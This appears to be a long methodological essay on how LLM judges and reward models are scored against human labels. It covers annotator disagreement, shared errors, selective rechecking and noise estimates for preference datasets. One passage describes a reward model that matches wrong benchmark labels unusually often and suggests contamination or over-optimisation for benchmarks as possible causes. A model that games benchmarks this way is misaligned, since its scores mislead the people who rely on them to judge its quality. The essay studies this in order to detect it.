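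Comparing the pooled distributions of human and model ratings can reveal habits that a correlation hides. Mistral Large, rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. But pooling can hide mistakes on individual items. On 38 comparisons between answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet was closer to the human distribution than GPT-4 was (a distance of 0.13 against 0.18), even though it matched the majority less often (50% against 61%). I would use the measure only alongside scores for each consensus group, as Elangovan and colleagues also recommend. Guerdan and colleagues add that the measure has the same problems as forced choice.

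### Whether judges can tell which items are contested

If disagreement is information, a good judge should be able to predict it. AI judges do seem able to identify contested items to some extent. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had two AI judges and two people mark answers to riddles. When the judges disagreed about an answer, the people disagreed about its accuracy 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate for other answers. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions on which three annotators had split. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagreed with each other far more on texts that people disagreed about.

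Predicting how many people will take each side is harder. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026) tried 60 setups on three tasks. It compared models trained to reason step by step on problems with checkable answers to models trained on human feedback. Training on checkable answers made predictions of disagreement worse, while asking the models trained on human feedback to reason step by step improved theirs. The models trained on checkable answers predicted the majority label better than the proportion of people who disagree. This is plausible, since their training rewards settling on one right answer.

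*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine AI judges with 100 human labels on each of 1,000 sentence pairs. It measured the difference by total variation distance, the share of votes that would have to change to make the two distributions match. The average distance was 0.192 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.345 on the third where they agreed least. The paper attributes the larger distance to judges making the same choices, which concentrates their votes on one label.

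Some of the increase is due to chance, because nine votes are a small sample. Nine people drawn from a 95/5 population would be off by about 0.06 on average, and nine from a 60/40 population by about 0.13. Both the panel's distances are well above those figures, so the panel was a poor stand-in for a group of people even on the clearer items.

A mixed panel of models might do better. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) found that pooling different models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but the models still had their own patterns of disagreement. A team could therefore get the proportion of each label right while the models disagree for different reasons than the people they replace.

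### When the "variation" is plain error

One objection to Plank is that a team could excuse careless labelling by calling it variation. She accepts that separating errors from real differences is an open problem, and Inoshita's results suggest that errors can be common. Inoshita's noise model assumes that an annotator usually draws a label from the item's true distribution but sometimes answers at random. The model can estimate the rate of random answers because each annotator labels many items and each item has several annotators. The estimates averaged 25.7% on a dataset about irony and 15.1% on one about offensive language.

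Before Inoshita removed this noise, irony appeared to be the more ambiguous subject. Afterwards the two error floors were almost the same, at 13.9% and 13.7%. If the model is right, much of the disagreement about irony was noise. But the model assumes that all annotators draw from the same distribution for an item, so it will treat someone with an unusual but sincere sense of irony as careless.

Asking the dissenters again is a direct way to check whether their labels are errors. Suppose 90 of 100 people call a comment harmless and 10 call it toxic. If everyone thinks it is harmless but mislabels 10% of the time, about nine of the 10 will change their label on a second reading. If the 10 really find it toxic, nearly all will repeat their label. On MNLI, where about 12% of labels differ from the majority, collecting a second label from every dissenter would add about 12% to the labelling cost.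 A team running this check should also ask some of the majority again, because they make mistakes too, and rechecking only the dissenters can only make an item look more settled.

Stable mistakes need a different test, and the best one is probably to ask annotators for their reasons. Plank suggests collecting short explanations along with the labels. If an annotator rejects an answer because "the code doesn't run", someone can run it to check. If the reason is that the answer is too long, there is nothing to check, and the label should be kept as a preference.

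*JudgeProfile* (2026) breaks judgments down in a similar way. Seven people compared pairs of answers overall and on individual attributes. On 21 pairs chosen because people disagreed about them, they agreed on the overall verdict 57.6% of the time and on the individual attributes 92.8% of the time. If people see the same merits and faults but weigh them differently, their disagreement is not a misreading that a third annotator's vote could correct.

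Twenty-one hand-picked cases can't show how common this is, and a high average over many attributes can hide disagreement about the important ones. When *JudgeProfile* ran the same comparison on AI judges that had picked different winners, the judges agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful but only 66.0% of the time about whether the final answer was correct. Disagreement about correctness usually means somebody is wrong, so a team should check those items before recording it as a difference of opinion.

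## Whether judges share the annotators' errors

Suppose a chatbot's answer confidently makes a false claim, and the annotator approves it. A judge scored against that label is marked wrong for catching the claim and right for missing it. The formulas for correcting a judge's score hold only if judges and annotators make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, both the raw and corrected scores can be misleading.

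### The covariance term

For yes-or-no labels, let a be the judge's true accuracy and h the annotator's. With independent mistakes, both are right on a share ah of the items. If they tend to get the same items right, the share is larger, and the excess is the covariance between the judge being right and the annotator being right:

c = (share of items on which both are right) − ah

A positive c raises agreement twice. The judge and the annotator are each right on a fixed number of items, so if they are right together more often, they must also be wrong together more often, which counts as agreement too. So

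judge's score against one annotator = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h) + 2c

The same formula gives human–human agreement, with h in place of a and the covariance between two annotators as c.

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and the covariance between any two annotators' correctness is 0.04. Two annotators then agree on 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.08, or 76% of items. A team that assumed independent mistakes would solve h² + (1 − h)² = 0.76 for accuracy h and conclude that its annotators are right 86% of the time.

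Now add a judge that is right 78% of the time and has a covariance of 0.05 with each annotator. It scores 0.624 + 0.044 + 0.10, or 76.8%. That is above human–human agreement, although the judge is less accurate than an annotator. In general, the judge's lead over human–human agreement is

(a − h)(2h − 1) + 2 × (judge–human covariance − human–human covariance)

Here the judge's lower accuracy costs it 1.2 points, and the extra covariance of 0.01 adds 2 points.

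Correcting for label noise makes the error larger. With an annotator accuracy of 86%, the judge's corrected accuracy is 87%. A more careful team that had measured its annotators' true accuracy of 80% would do even worse, because the correction would then give almost 95%. The agreement figures can't reveal the problem, since two very different situations produce them:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
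|---|---|---|
| Annotator accuracy | 86% | 80% |
| Judge accuracy | 87% | 78% |
| Covariance between two annotators | 0 | 0.04 |
| Covariance between judge and annotator | 0 | 0.05 |
| Human–human agreement | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Judge's score against one annotator | 76.8% | 76.8% |

The correction for unequal error rates has the same weakness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* states that the judge's verdict must be independent of the annotator's, both among answers that are really right and among those that are really wrong.

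In the earlier example of 2,000 answers, 600 were wrong and annotators approved 20% of those. The judge appeared to approve 20% of bad answers, and the correction cut this to 10%. But the same counts also fit a judge that approves 120 of the 600 wrong answers, provided that annotators approved 69 of those 120. If the judge's and annotators' errors were independent, we would expect only 24. In that case the judge's true rate of false approvals is 20%, and the corrected figure of 10% is too low.

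### How a worse judge can come out ahead

Independent noise shrinks the gap between two judges but leaves the better one in front. Shared mistakes can put the worse one in front. Take 100 pairwise items, 10 of which have the wrong gold label:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 items with correct labels | 85 | 86 |
| Right on the 10 mislabelled items | 9 | 3 |
| True accuracy | 94% | 89% |
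| Score against the gold labels | 86% | 93% |

Judge A is five points more accurate than Judge B but scores seven points lower against the annotators' labels, because Judge B gets seven points for repeating wrong labels and Judge A gets one.

Correcting both scores for 10% wrong labels gives 95% for Judge A, which is close to the truth, and 104% for Judge B, which the team can at least see is impossible. If Judge B were right on only 80 of the 90 correctly labeled items, its true accuracy would be 83% and its score 87%, but its corrected accuracy would be a believable 96%.

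With two possible labels, the lower bound of Xu and colleagues fails only if a judge repeats more than half of the annotators' wrong labels. Judge B does, so its raw score is above its true accuracy. The 78% judge repeats 47% of them and is wrong on 16% of the items that annotators label correctly. Its raw score of 76.8% is therefore slightly below its true accuracy, although its corrected score is far above it.

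Item difficulty alone can produce a positive covariance, without any bias, because people and judges tend to fail on the same hard items. In Xu and colleagues' test with pictures of coloured objects, the covariance between workers works out at about 0.01 for colour and 0.02 for shape. A good judge is usually still more likely to be right than wrong on hard items, so difficulty tends to make the correction inaccurate without making the raw score too high.

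A bias that the judge shares with the annotators is more dangerous because it can lead the judge to the same wrong answer. Vague instructions can do this too. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in language generation, notes that vague instructions may lead all the annotators to do a slightly different task from the intended one. A judge given the same instructions could easily do the same.

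### Factual errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors from annotators. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, with no such instruction for a baseline group. Online workers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers also checked a sample of about 60 texts in each style.

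The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the task. The last two columns are estimates that treat the researchers' own marks as correct and assume that both error rates apply to the same texts:

| Style | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found one | Score of a judge that never reports an error | Highest possible score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
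| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 95.7% | 84.0% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 77.6% |

The assertive texts had the most errors, but the workers found the fewest in them. Measured against the workers' labels, a judge that approved every assertive text would be about 98% accurate, while a perfect judge would be less than 78% accurate. Kappa would be zero for the judge that approved everything, because its answer never varies, but high for a judge that reported the same few errors as the workers.

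The problem occurred even though several people rated each text, so a majority vote doesn't fix it. The workers' agreement wasn't low enough to raise concern either. In the study's first experiment, their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

The researchers' own error rates come from small samples, in which only about six cautious texts and 14 assertive ones contained errors. Some of the difference in error rates is real, since the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Still, the workers missed so many errors in the assertive texts that sampling error can't plausibly explain it.

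Lack of time might explain the annotators' errors. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of texts at a median rate above £13 an hour. That implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. A judge that misses errors because it lacks knowledge or is swayed by a confident tone would have a different weakness that happens to show up on the same texts.

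In a separate analysis, the workers' assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. As Hosking and colleagues say, this could mean that people reward assertive writing or that better answers sound more assertive.

Evidence that AI judges share this weakness is more mixed. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists it among known judge biases and says that a subtle mistake in confident language may still get a high score. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) offers a possible cause. Language models learn from human writing, and all five models tested overestimated the chance that their own answers were correct, by 20% to 60%. However, overconfidence in their own answers does not show that models believe someone else's confident mistakes.

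A test in *JEV-as-a-Judge* is closer to the point. JEV is a judge that returns a verdict and probabilities without writing out any reasoning. The test used RM-Bench's mathematics items, which have known final answers and come in plain and elaborate styles. The judges' accuracy was:

| | Correct answer is more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 86.3% | 80.1% | 73.2% |
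| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

Presentation changed JEV's results by 13 points but barely affected GPT-6's. So judges seem to differ in how easily a polished wrong answer sways them, and a stronger judge can be almost unaffected, at least in mathematics. But elaborate formatting is different from a confident tone, and no annotators judged these pairs for comparison.

### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

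Land and Bikel also checked whether any model matched their flagged labels unusually often. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model with a high score on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, stood out on the judge benchmarks, where it agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Most of the other reward models behaved like general language models, as did Skywork on the multiple-choice exams.

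A gap of that size matters on a leaderboard. If two reward models do equally well on the correctly labeled items of a pairwise benchmark with 5% wrong labels, the one that agrees with 78% of the wrong labels will score two points higher than the one that agrees with 38%, even though its true accuracy is two points lower.

Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. One is accidental contamination. Skywork was trained on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same sources, so its training data may have included the wrong labels. The other is over-optimisation for particular benchmarks, since a public benchmark can influence how developers generate synthetic training data and which version of a model they release. The models' answers don't show which explanation is correct, and Skywork's developers haven't released the training data for this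 version. Land and Bikel add that a model may share a benchmark's labelling rule for some other reason, so they treat high agreement with wrong labels as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

Neither explanation requires the model to share a human weakness. A benchmark with new items would help show whether the model really prefers the kind of answer that misleads annotators, because that preference should remain on new items and any advantage from having seen the labels should not.

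The 38% for the other models probably understates how often judges repeat wrong labels. Land and Bikel's method flags a label only when strong models tend to reject it, so it misses mistakes that those models share with the label. GPT-5.4 was on the panel and had also classified the flagged labels. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that this doesn't rule out biases common to the whole panel.

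### JEV and GPT-6 under human labels

*JEV-as-a-Judge* has a real example of a ranking that changed with the labels. Its human reviewer, a member of the research team, labelled the 163 items on which JEV or GPT-6 had missed the gold label, plus 20 controls on which both had matched it. The reviewer couldn't see the gold labels or the judges' verdicts, and the researchers shuffled the order of the answers. The reviewer could use reference works, calculators and code, but not language models, and could decline to pick a winner.

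The judges disagreed with each other on 108 of the items. For those, the results were:

| | JudgeBench | RewardBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the review set | 350 | 400 | 240 |
| Items on which the judges disagreed | 69 | 29 | 10 |
| Gold label favours JEV / GPT-6 | 9 / 60 | 12 / 17 | 6 / 4 |
| Human review favours JEV / GPT-6 / neither | 1 / 57 / 11 | 5 / 17 / 7 | 2 / 8 / 0 |
| JEV's lead over GPT-6, gold labels | −14.6 points | −1.3 points | +0.8 points |
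| JEV's lead over GPT-6, human review | −16.0 points | −3.0 points | −2.5 points |

GPT-6 gained on all three benchmarks. On HaluEval the order reversed, but this is based on only 10 items. Of the 108 disputed items across the three benchmarks, the gold labels credited JEV with 27 and the human review credited it with 8. GPT-6's total barely changed, from 81 to 82.

So the weaker judge had gained more from faulty and doubtful labels. This could mean that JEV shares mistakes with the labels, but it could also happen without shared bias. A judge that makes more mistakes will match more wrong labels by chance, and when it alone matches a label that a much stronger judge rejects, it is natural to suspect the label.

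The JudgeBench result is the strongest. On the disputed items, the human review favoured GPT-6 by 27 to 0 in reasoning, 9 to 0 in coding and 7 to 0 in mathematics. A reviewer can check these items by working out the answer or running the program, so a preference for GPT-6's style is unlikely to explain the result. The interval for the gap, 12.3 to 20.0 points, is also far from zero.

The result for RewardBench is less certain because more of its items depend on preference. The researchers had planned to use a second human reviewer but used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead. Its kappa with the human reviewer was 0.81 on HaluEval, 0.74 on JudgeBench and only 0.29 on RewardBench. One of the researchers, who had already seen the overall results, settled the 39 items on which the two disagreed. Nobody rechecked the items on which they agreed, so any mistake they shared would have remained.

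Any errors that both judges share with the labels are among the 827 items on which JEV and GPT-6 both gave the gold label. The 20 controls are a small sample of these items. The review confirmed 18 of their labels, was undecided on two and found none wrong. Even if about 14% of the 827 labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no wrong label about one time in 20.

The labels in these benchmarks also come largely from rules and answer keys, not from annotators' votes. A strong judge is unlikely to share the errors that a badly written rule causes. It might share many more errors with tired crowd workers, but the review doesn't test that.

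### Errors that judges share with each other

There is much more evidence that judges share errors with each other than that they share them with annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.39, and all nine judges missed the gold label on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected.

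These correlations are between judges, whereas the covariance in the formula is between a judge and a person. Some of the mistakes judges share set them apart from people. About half of the confusions on those 51 pairs came from judges reporting a contradiction where the gold label had none, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the gold labels. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors, and each rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Habits like these lower a judge's score against people.

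In that paper, language-model judges repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors. The paper suggests that judges may read the rubric too literally, miss conventions that raters never wrote down, share assumptions from training or hesitate to give top marks. On some items, the raters may have disagreed. The paper's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Wrong gold labels can make judges' errors look more similar than they are. If two judges are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, but 5% of the gold labels are wrong, then each judge appears to miss 9.5% of items and their apparent errors correlate at about 0.45. For judges that are right 80% of the time, the same labels produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

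Scored against the gold labels, JEV made 30 errors on 240 HaluEval answers and GPT-6 made 32. Both were marked wrong on 26 of the same answers, but human reviewers found that on 24 of those the judges were right and the gold label was wrong.

### Testing for shared errors with checkable answers

To measure the covariance, a team needs items whose correct answers it can establish without relying on annotators' opinions, for example by running code, solving the problem or looking up a fact. Its usual annotators should label these items in the usual way, without seeing the answers. The team then calculates the judge's accuracy separately on the items that an annotator got right and on those the annotator got wrong. If mistakes are independent, the two figures will be about the same. The covariance is

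c = h × (judge's accuracy where the annotator is right − judge's overall accuracy)

For the 78% judge, that is 0.8 × (0.8425 − 0.78) = 0.05. The team can use this value in the agreement formula instead of assuming it is zero.

If annotators are right 80% of the time, they get only about 100 of 500 items wrong. The 78%-accurate judge's error rate on those items, 47%, would therefore have a margin of about 10 points either way. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish from the judge's 16% error rate on the other items, but not to show whether the judge repeats more or less than half of the annotators' mistakes.

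A team that suspects a bias can build pairs of answers to trigger it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one that sounds authoritative. One pair answers the question of what happens to hair and fingernails after death. The correct answer says that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one calls their growth "an indisputable fact". Teams usually run such tests only on judges. Showing annotators the same pairs would reveal whether judges and annotators both prefer the authoritative answer or only one group does.

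Many judging tasks have no answer to check. A judge might share few of the annotators' mistakes in arithmetic but still share their preference for long or flattering replies, so results from mathematics and code can't settle whether judges share the annotators' errors in open-ended chat.

*JABER* (2026) uses a statistical method that allows for two explanations whenever humans and judges agree, either that the label is correct or that they share a bias, and updates the odds as new judgments arrive. Agreement figures alone can fit both explanations equally well, as the 76% example shows, so such a method needs either trusted labels or strong assumptions about how bias works. Hossain and colleagues also recommend trusted examples, which they advise teams to use to pick a voting method for a panel of judges before applying it to new data.

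## Whether a model's disagreement with a label shows that the label is wrong

Few teams can recheck every gold label, so most audits start with the items where a model disagreed with the label. Suppose a judge matches 80 of 100 yes-or-no labels. A reviewer rechecks the 20 disagreements and overturns eight of the labels, which raises the judge's score to 88%. Nobody has rechecked the 80 matches. If four of those labels are also wrong, the judge made the same mistakes as the annotators, and its true accuracy is 84%.

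Rechecking only the labels a judge disagreed with can raise its score but never lower it. With two possible labels, overturning a label that the judge missed gives the judge a point, and the judge keeps every point it earned by matching a wrong label. Suppose a judge matches 80 of 100 labels. Even a reviewer who decided each of the 20 misses by coin toss would overturn about ten labels and raise the judge's score to about 90%. If the same reviewer tossed a coin for all 100 items, the judge would score about 50%.

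### What a disagreement is worth as evidence

How likely a disputed label is to be wrong depends on how common wrong labels are and on how selectively the judge rejects them:

odds that a disputed label is wrong = (wrong labels / right labels) × (rate at which the judge rejects wrong labels / rate at which it rejects right ones)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, so that the first ratio is 1 to 19:

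| Judge rejects wrong labels | Judge rejects right labels | Chance that a disputed label is wrong | Wrong labels the judge doesn't dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 2 or 3 |
| 50% | 5% | 34% | 25 |

The judge in the first row makes its mistakes independently of the annotators and is only as accurate as the labels, so when it disagrees with a label, the judge and the label are equally likely to be right. A more accurate judge would be right more often when it disagreed. The judge in the second row is also right on 95% of the correctly labelled items, but it repeats half of the annotators' mistakes. It is therefore less likely to be right when it disagrees with a label, and rechecking those disagreements can't find the mistakes it repeats.

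A model's confidence helps show whether its disagreement with a label is correct. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used language models to flag suspicious labels in existing datasets and estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. When a model was more than 95% confident in a different label, over two-thirds of the labels it disputed were human errors. Confident disagreement is therefore a very good reason to recheck a label, but a team that accepted the model's answer without checking could introduce a new error in up to a third of these cases.

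Nahum and colleagues also found that models may perform up to 15% better than reported when human labeling errors are not counted against them. If only disputed labels are rechecked, that gain is an upper estimate, for the same reason that the judge above appears to be 88% accurate rather than 84%.

### Noise estimates for preference datasets

Developers train reward models on hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, too many for people to recheck. Some researchers therefore define a wrong label as one that a model disagrees with, without human review.

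In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared reward models' scores with the human labels in HH-RLHF, a set of about 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies in which people picked the more helpful or more harmless one. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the ten differences to get the "preference strength". For about 25% of the pairs it was below zero, meaning that the models, on average, scored the rejected reply higher even though they had trained on a label that favoured the other one.

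As a check on the measure, GPT-4 relabeled a separate set of pairs, sorted by preference strength into groups of 500. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the lowest group, 54.4% of a group near zero and 95.6% of the highest group. Many of the pairs near zero probably have no right answer. In one, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and the two replies are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

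The measure clearly carries some information, but GPT-4 is also a language model and may share preferences with the reward models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that reward models trained on the lowest-strength pairs performed worse than chance, and that flipping those labels fixed this. They ran these analyses on a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned, so the improvement partly reflects agreement with GPT-4.

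Human agreement figures give a similar number. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 75% of the time, and a single label would be wrong about 25% of the time. This doesn't confirm the estimate from preference strength, because both methods count every disagreement as an error. Suppose 75% of annotators like longer replies and 25% like shorter ones. A reward model would learn to prefer longer replies and would give a negative strength to nearly every label from the annotators who like shorter ones. The estimated noise would be about 25%, even if no label was a mistake.

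*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) went further and changed the labels. It proposes a method for training a reward model with few human labels, and testing the method required a set of labels to treat as correct. Following the earlier approach, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human labels and flipped the label of every pair to which the model gave a negative strength. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The two 25% figures for HH-RLHF don't corroborate each other, because they come from nearly the same procedure.

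The reward model agreed with about 75% of the original labels, and it agrees with all of the new ones because it chose which labels to flip. This is an extreme case of selective rechecking, in which the judge is also the reviewer. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report that RLTHF reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF with human labels for only 6% of the data. They used the flipped labels as ground truth in all of their experiments, so this figure measures agreement with labels that a reward model had already edited. Those labels should be easier for another reward model to predict than the original ones.

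They did test whether flipping helped. They trained one chatbot on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, then measured how often each produced a better answer than the model they had started from:

| Labels used for training | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, so its standard error is roughly 0.8 points. The gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be due to chance, but the gain on TL;DR could easily be chance.

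Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more wrong labels than it introduced, but the margin could be small. If 15 of every 25 flips were right, the dataset would contain fewer errors than before, even though 40% of the flips were mistakes. The flipped labels are also more consistent with one another, which makes them easier to learn from whether or not they are closer to what people want. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the wins, so the result shows that the flipped labels are closer to Claude's preferences, which may differ from people's.

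Training results reveal little about how many of a dataset's labels are wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and reported that reward models were barely affected until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. The effect was larger than that suggests, since with 30% flipped the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Random flips mainly made the models less confident, pulling their predicted probabilities towards 50%, but the models usually still ranked the better answer higher. A dataset can therefore contain many wrong labels and still train a decent reward model. Confidence did fall faster on HH-RLHF than on some other datasets, which suggests that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with.

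Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give much higher figures for some datasets and much lower ones for others. They used Cleanlab, software based on the method that Northcutt and colleagues had used to find mislabelled photographs, and counted every sample it flagged as noisy:

| Dataset | Source of the estimate | What counts as noise | Estimated noise |
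|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Ten reward models prefer the rejected reply on average | about 25% |
| HH-RLHF | Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | One reward model prefers the rejected reply | 25% |
| HH-RLHF | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the sample | 38.97% |
| TL;DR | Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | One reward model prefers the rejected summary | 20% |
| SHP (pairs of Reddit replies) | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the sample | 47.77% |
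| HelpSteer (rated answers) | Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags the sample | 3.58% |

Much of the gap between 25% and 39% for HH-RLHF probably comes from measuring single replies instead of pairs. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in the dataset, almost exactly twice the number of pairs, which suggests that they labelled each reply separately as good or bad. But "chosen" only means better than one particular alternative. If both replies in a pair are excellent, one of them still gets the label "bad". A model that sees that reply on its own will reasonably disagree, and Cleanlab can flag the sample even though nobody made a mistake.

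A second difference is that the reward models behind the 25% figures were trained on the labels they disagreed with. A model can memorise some wrong labels and then agree with them, which lowers the number of disagreements. Cleanlab is designed to work from predictions on items that the model hasn't trained on.

The figure for SHP is close to the 50% that guessing would produce on evenly split labels. The more likely explanation is that a model looking at one Reddit reply can hardly tell whether it was preferred to another, though it could also be that nearly half the labels are wrong. HelpSteer's labels should be much easier to predict from the answer alone, because they are ratings of single answers on a scale from 0 to 4, which Pan and colleagues converted to good and bad for their experiments.

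All these methods measure how predictable the labels are. A weak model disagrees with more labels than a strong one, so it gives a higher noise estimate. A labeller with a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer reply, would produce labels that a model can predict almost perfectly, and the estimated noise would be close to zero. UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, has an estimate of only 6.09%, which may reflect GPT-4's consistency more than its accuracy.

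The choice of estimate matters in practice because Pan and colleagues' training method leaves out a share of the data equal to the estimated noise. It would discard nearly half of SHP. Their main experiments used three datasets with low estimates and treated the original labels as correct, so they don't show whether the higher estimates are right.

### Fifty RewardBench items that models kept missing

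When people check labels that models dispute, they don't always side with the models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* sampled 50 RewardBench items from those that its ten best reward models missed most often. Three doctoral students specialising in language processing judged each item, and their majority agreed with the label on 49 of the 50 (98%). If disagreement from ten models were good evidence of a wrong label, the students should have rejected many more than one.

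This seems to conflict with the item-response audit, in which Land and Bikel flagged more than 10% of the items in several subsets and confirmed that most of the flagged labels were bad. Differences in model strength explain much of the conflict. The 40 models in the reward-modelling paper had at most 10.3 billion parameters, and the best scored 88.1% on RewardBench. On the harder chat questions, the best result was about 75%. Models like these make many mistakes of their own, and the items they miss most often are mainly the hard ones. Land and Bikel instead looked for labels that strong models reject more often than weak ones do.

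The judgments of ten such models also aren't independent, because all ten trained on the same small set of preference data and are likely to have picked up the same gaps and tendencies. When they all miss an item, the cause may well be something missing from that data.

The sample also probably contained few items from ordinary chat, RewardBench's worst subset. Land and Bikel flagged 13% of the items there but under 1% of the reasoning items. The ten strongest models all scored about 94% or higher on ordinary chat, so few of their most-missed items can have come from it. Its labels prefer the response from whichever model usually wins, and a small reward model that has learned to favour that model's style will match the wrong labels as well as the right ones. A search for items that such reward models miss would therefore skip those wrong labels.

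The sample of 50 items is also small, and one wrong label in 50 is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11% among the most-missed items. The paper doesn't say whether the students could see the benchmark's labels. If they could, some may have been inclined to accept them. So the check is good evidence that small reward models' misses are mostly the models' errors, but weak evidence that RewardBench as a whole has few wrong labels. A stronger model is more likely to be right when it disagrees. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the blinded reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 82 of the 108 items where GPT-6 and a weaker judge disagreed.

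### Rechecking hallucination labels with the models' reasons in view

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked labels in a way that probably favoured the models. They used two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, whose labels record whether a summary contains anything the article doesn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged every summary, gave a short reason, and quoted the phrase containing any unsupported claim they found.

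When the label and the two models didn't all agree, the summary went to two adjudicators, both authors of the paper, who reviewed up to 100 per dataset. They couldn't see each other's decisions at first, but they could see the original label and both models' reasons and quotations. They had no special experience with the task and relied on their own understanding of what counts as a hallucination.

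| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the dataset | 235 | 1,600 |
| Summaries on which the label and both models didn't all agree | 41 | 242 |
| Summaries rechecked | 41 | 100 |
| Labels overturned | 22 (54%) | 78 (78%) |
| Overturned where the label was "supported" and a model quoted an error | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| Overturned where the label was "unsupported" and a model found no error | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

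On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%, so the gap between the models grew from four summaries to 14.

Using two models reduced the bias of selective rechecking. GPT-5 Mini gained 16 summaries on which the adjudicators sided with it against the label, but it lost six on which it had matched a wrong label and Gemini hadn't. Rechecking only GPT-5 Mini's misses would not have found those six. Using two models still cannot detect errors that both share with the label. Atasoy and colleagues kept the label on all 194 summaries where the three agreed. If ten of those labels are also wrong, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy falls back to its original 86.0%, and Gemini's falls to 91.9%.

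The results for SummEval are harder to use. The recheck covered the first 100 of the 242 conflicts, not a random selection, and Atasoy and colleagues extrapolated to the rest. Their estimates can't be right, because they have the label and both models agreeing on 92.4% of summaries but each model matching the label on only about 91%, and all three can't agree more often than one model matches the label. If the first 100 conflicts are typical, applying their results to the others would give about 95% for GPT-5 Mini, up from 88.7%, and 97% for Gemini, up from 86.9%, reversing the order of the two models.

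The main reason to doubt the size of these gains is anchoring, the tendency to drift towards an answer one has already seen. The adjudicators saw a reasoned argument from each model but only a label from the original annotators. The last two rows of the table are consistent with anchoring. When a model quoted a phrase as unsupported, which was the most persuasive evidence it could give, the adjudicators accepted the claim almost every time. When a model found no error, it had no phrase to quote, and the adjudicators were much more likely to keep the label.

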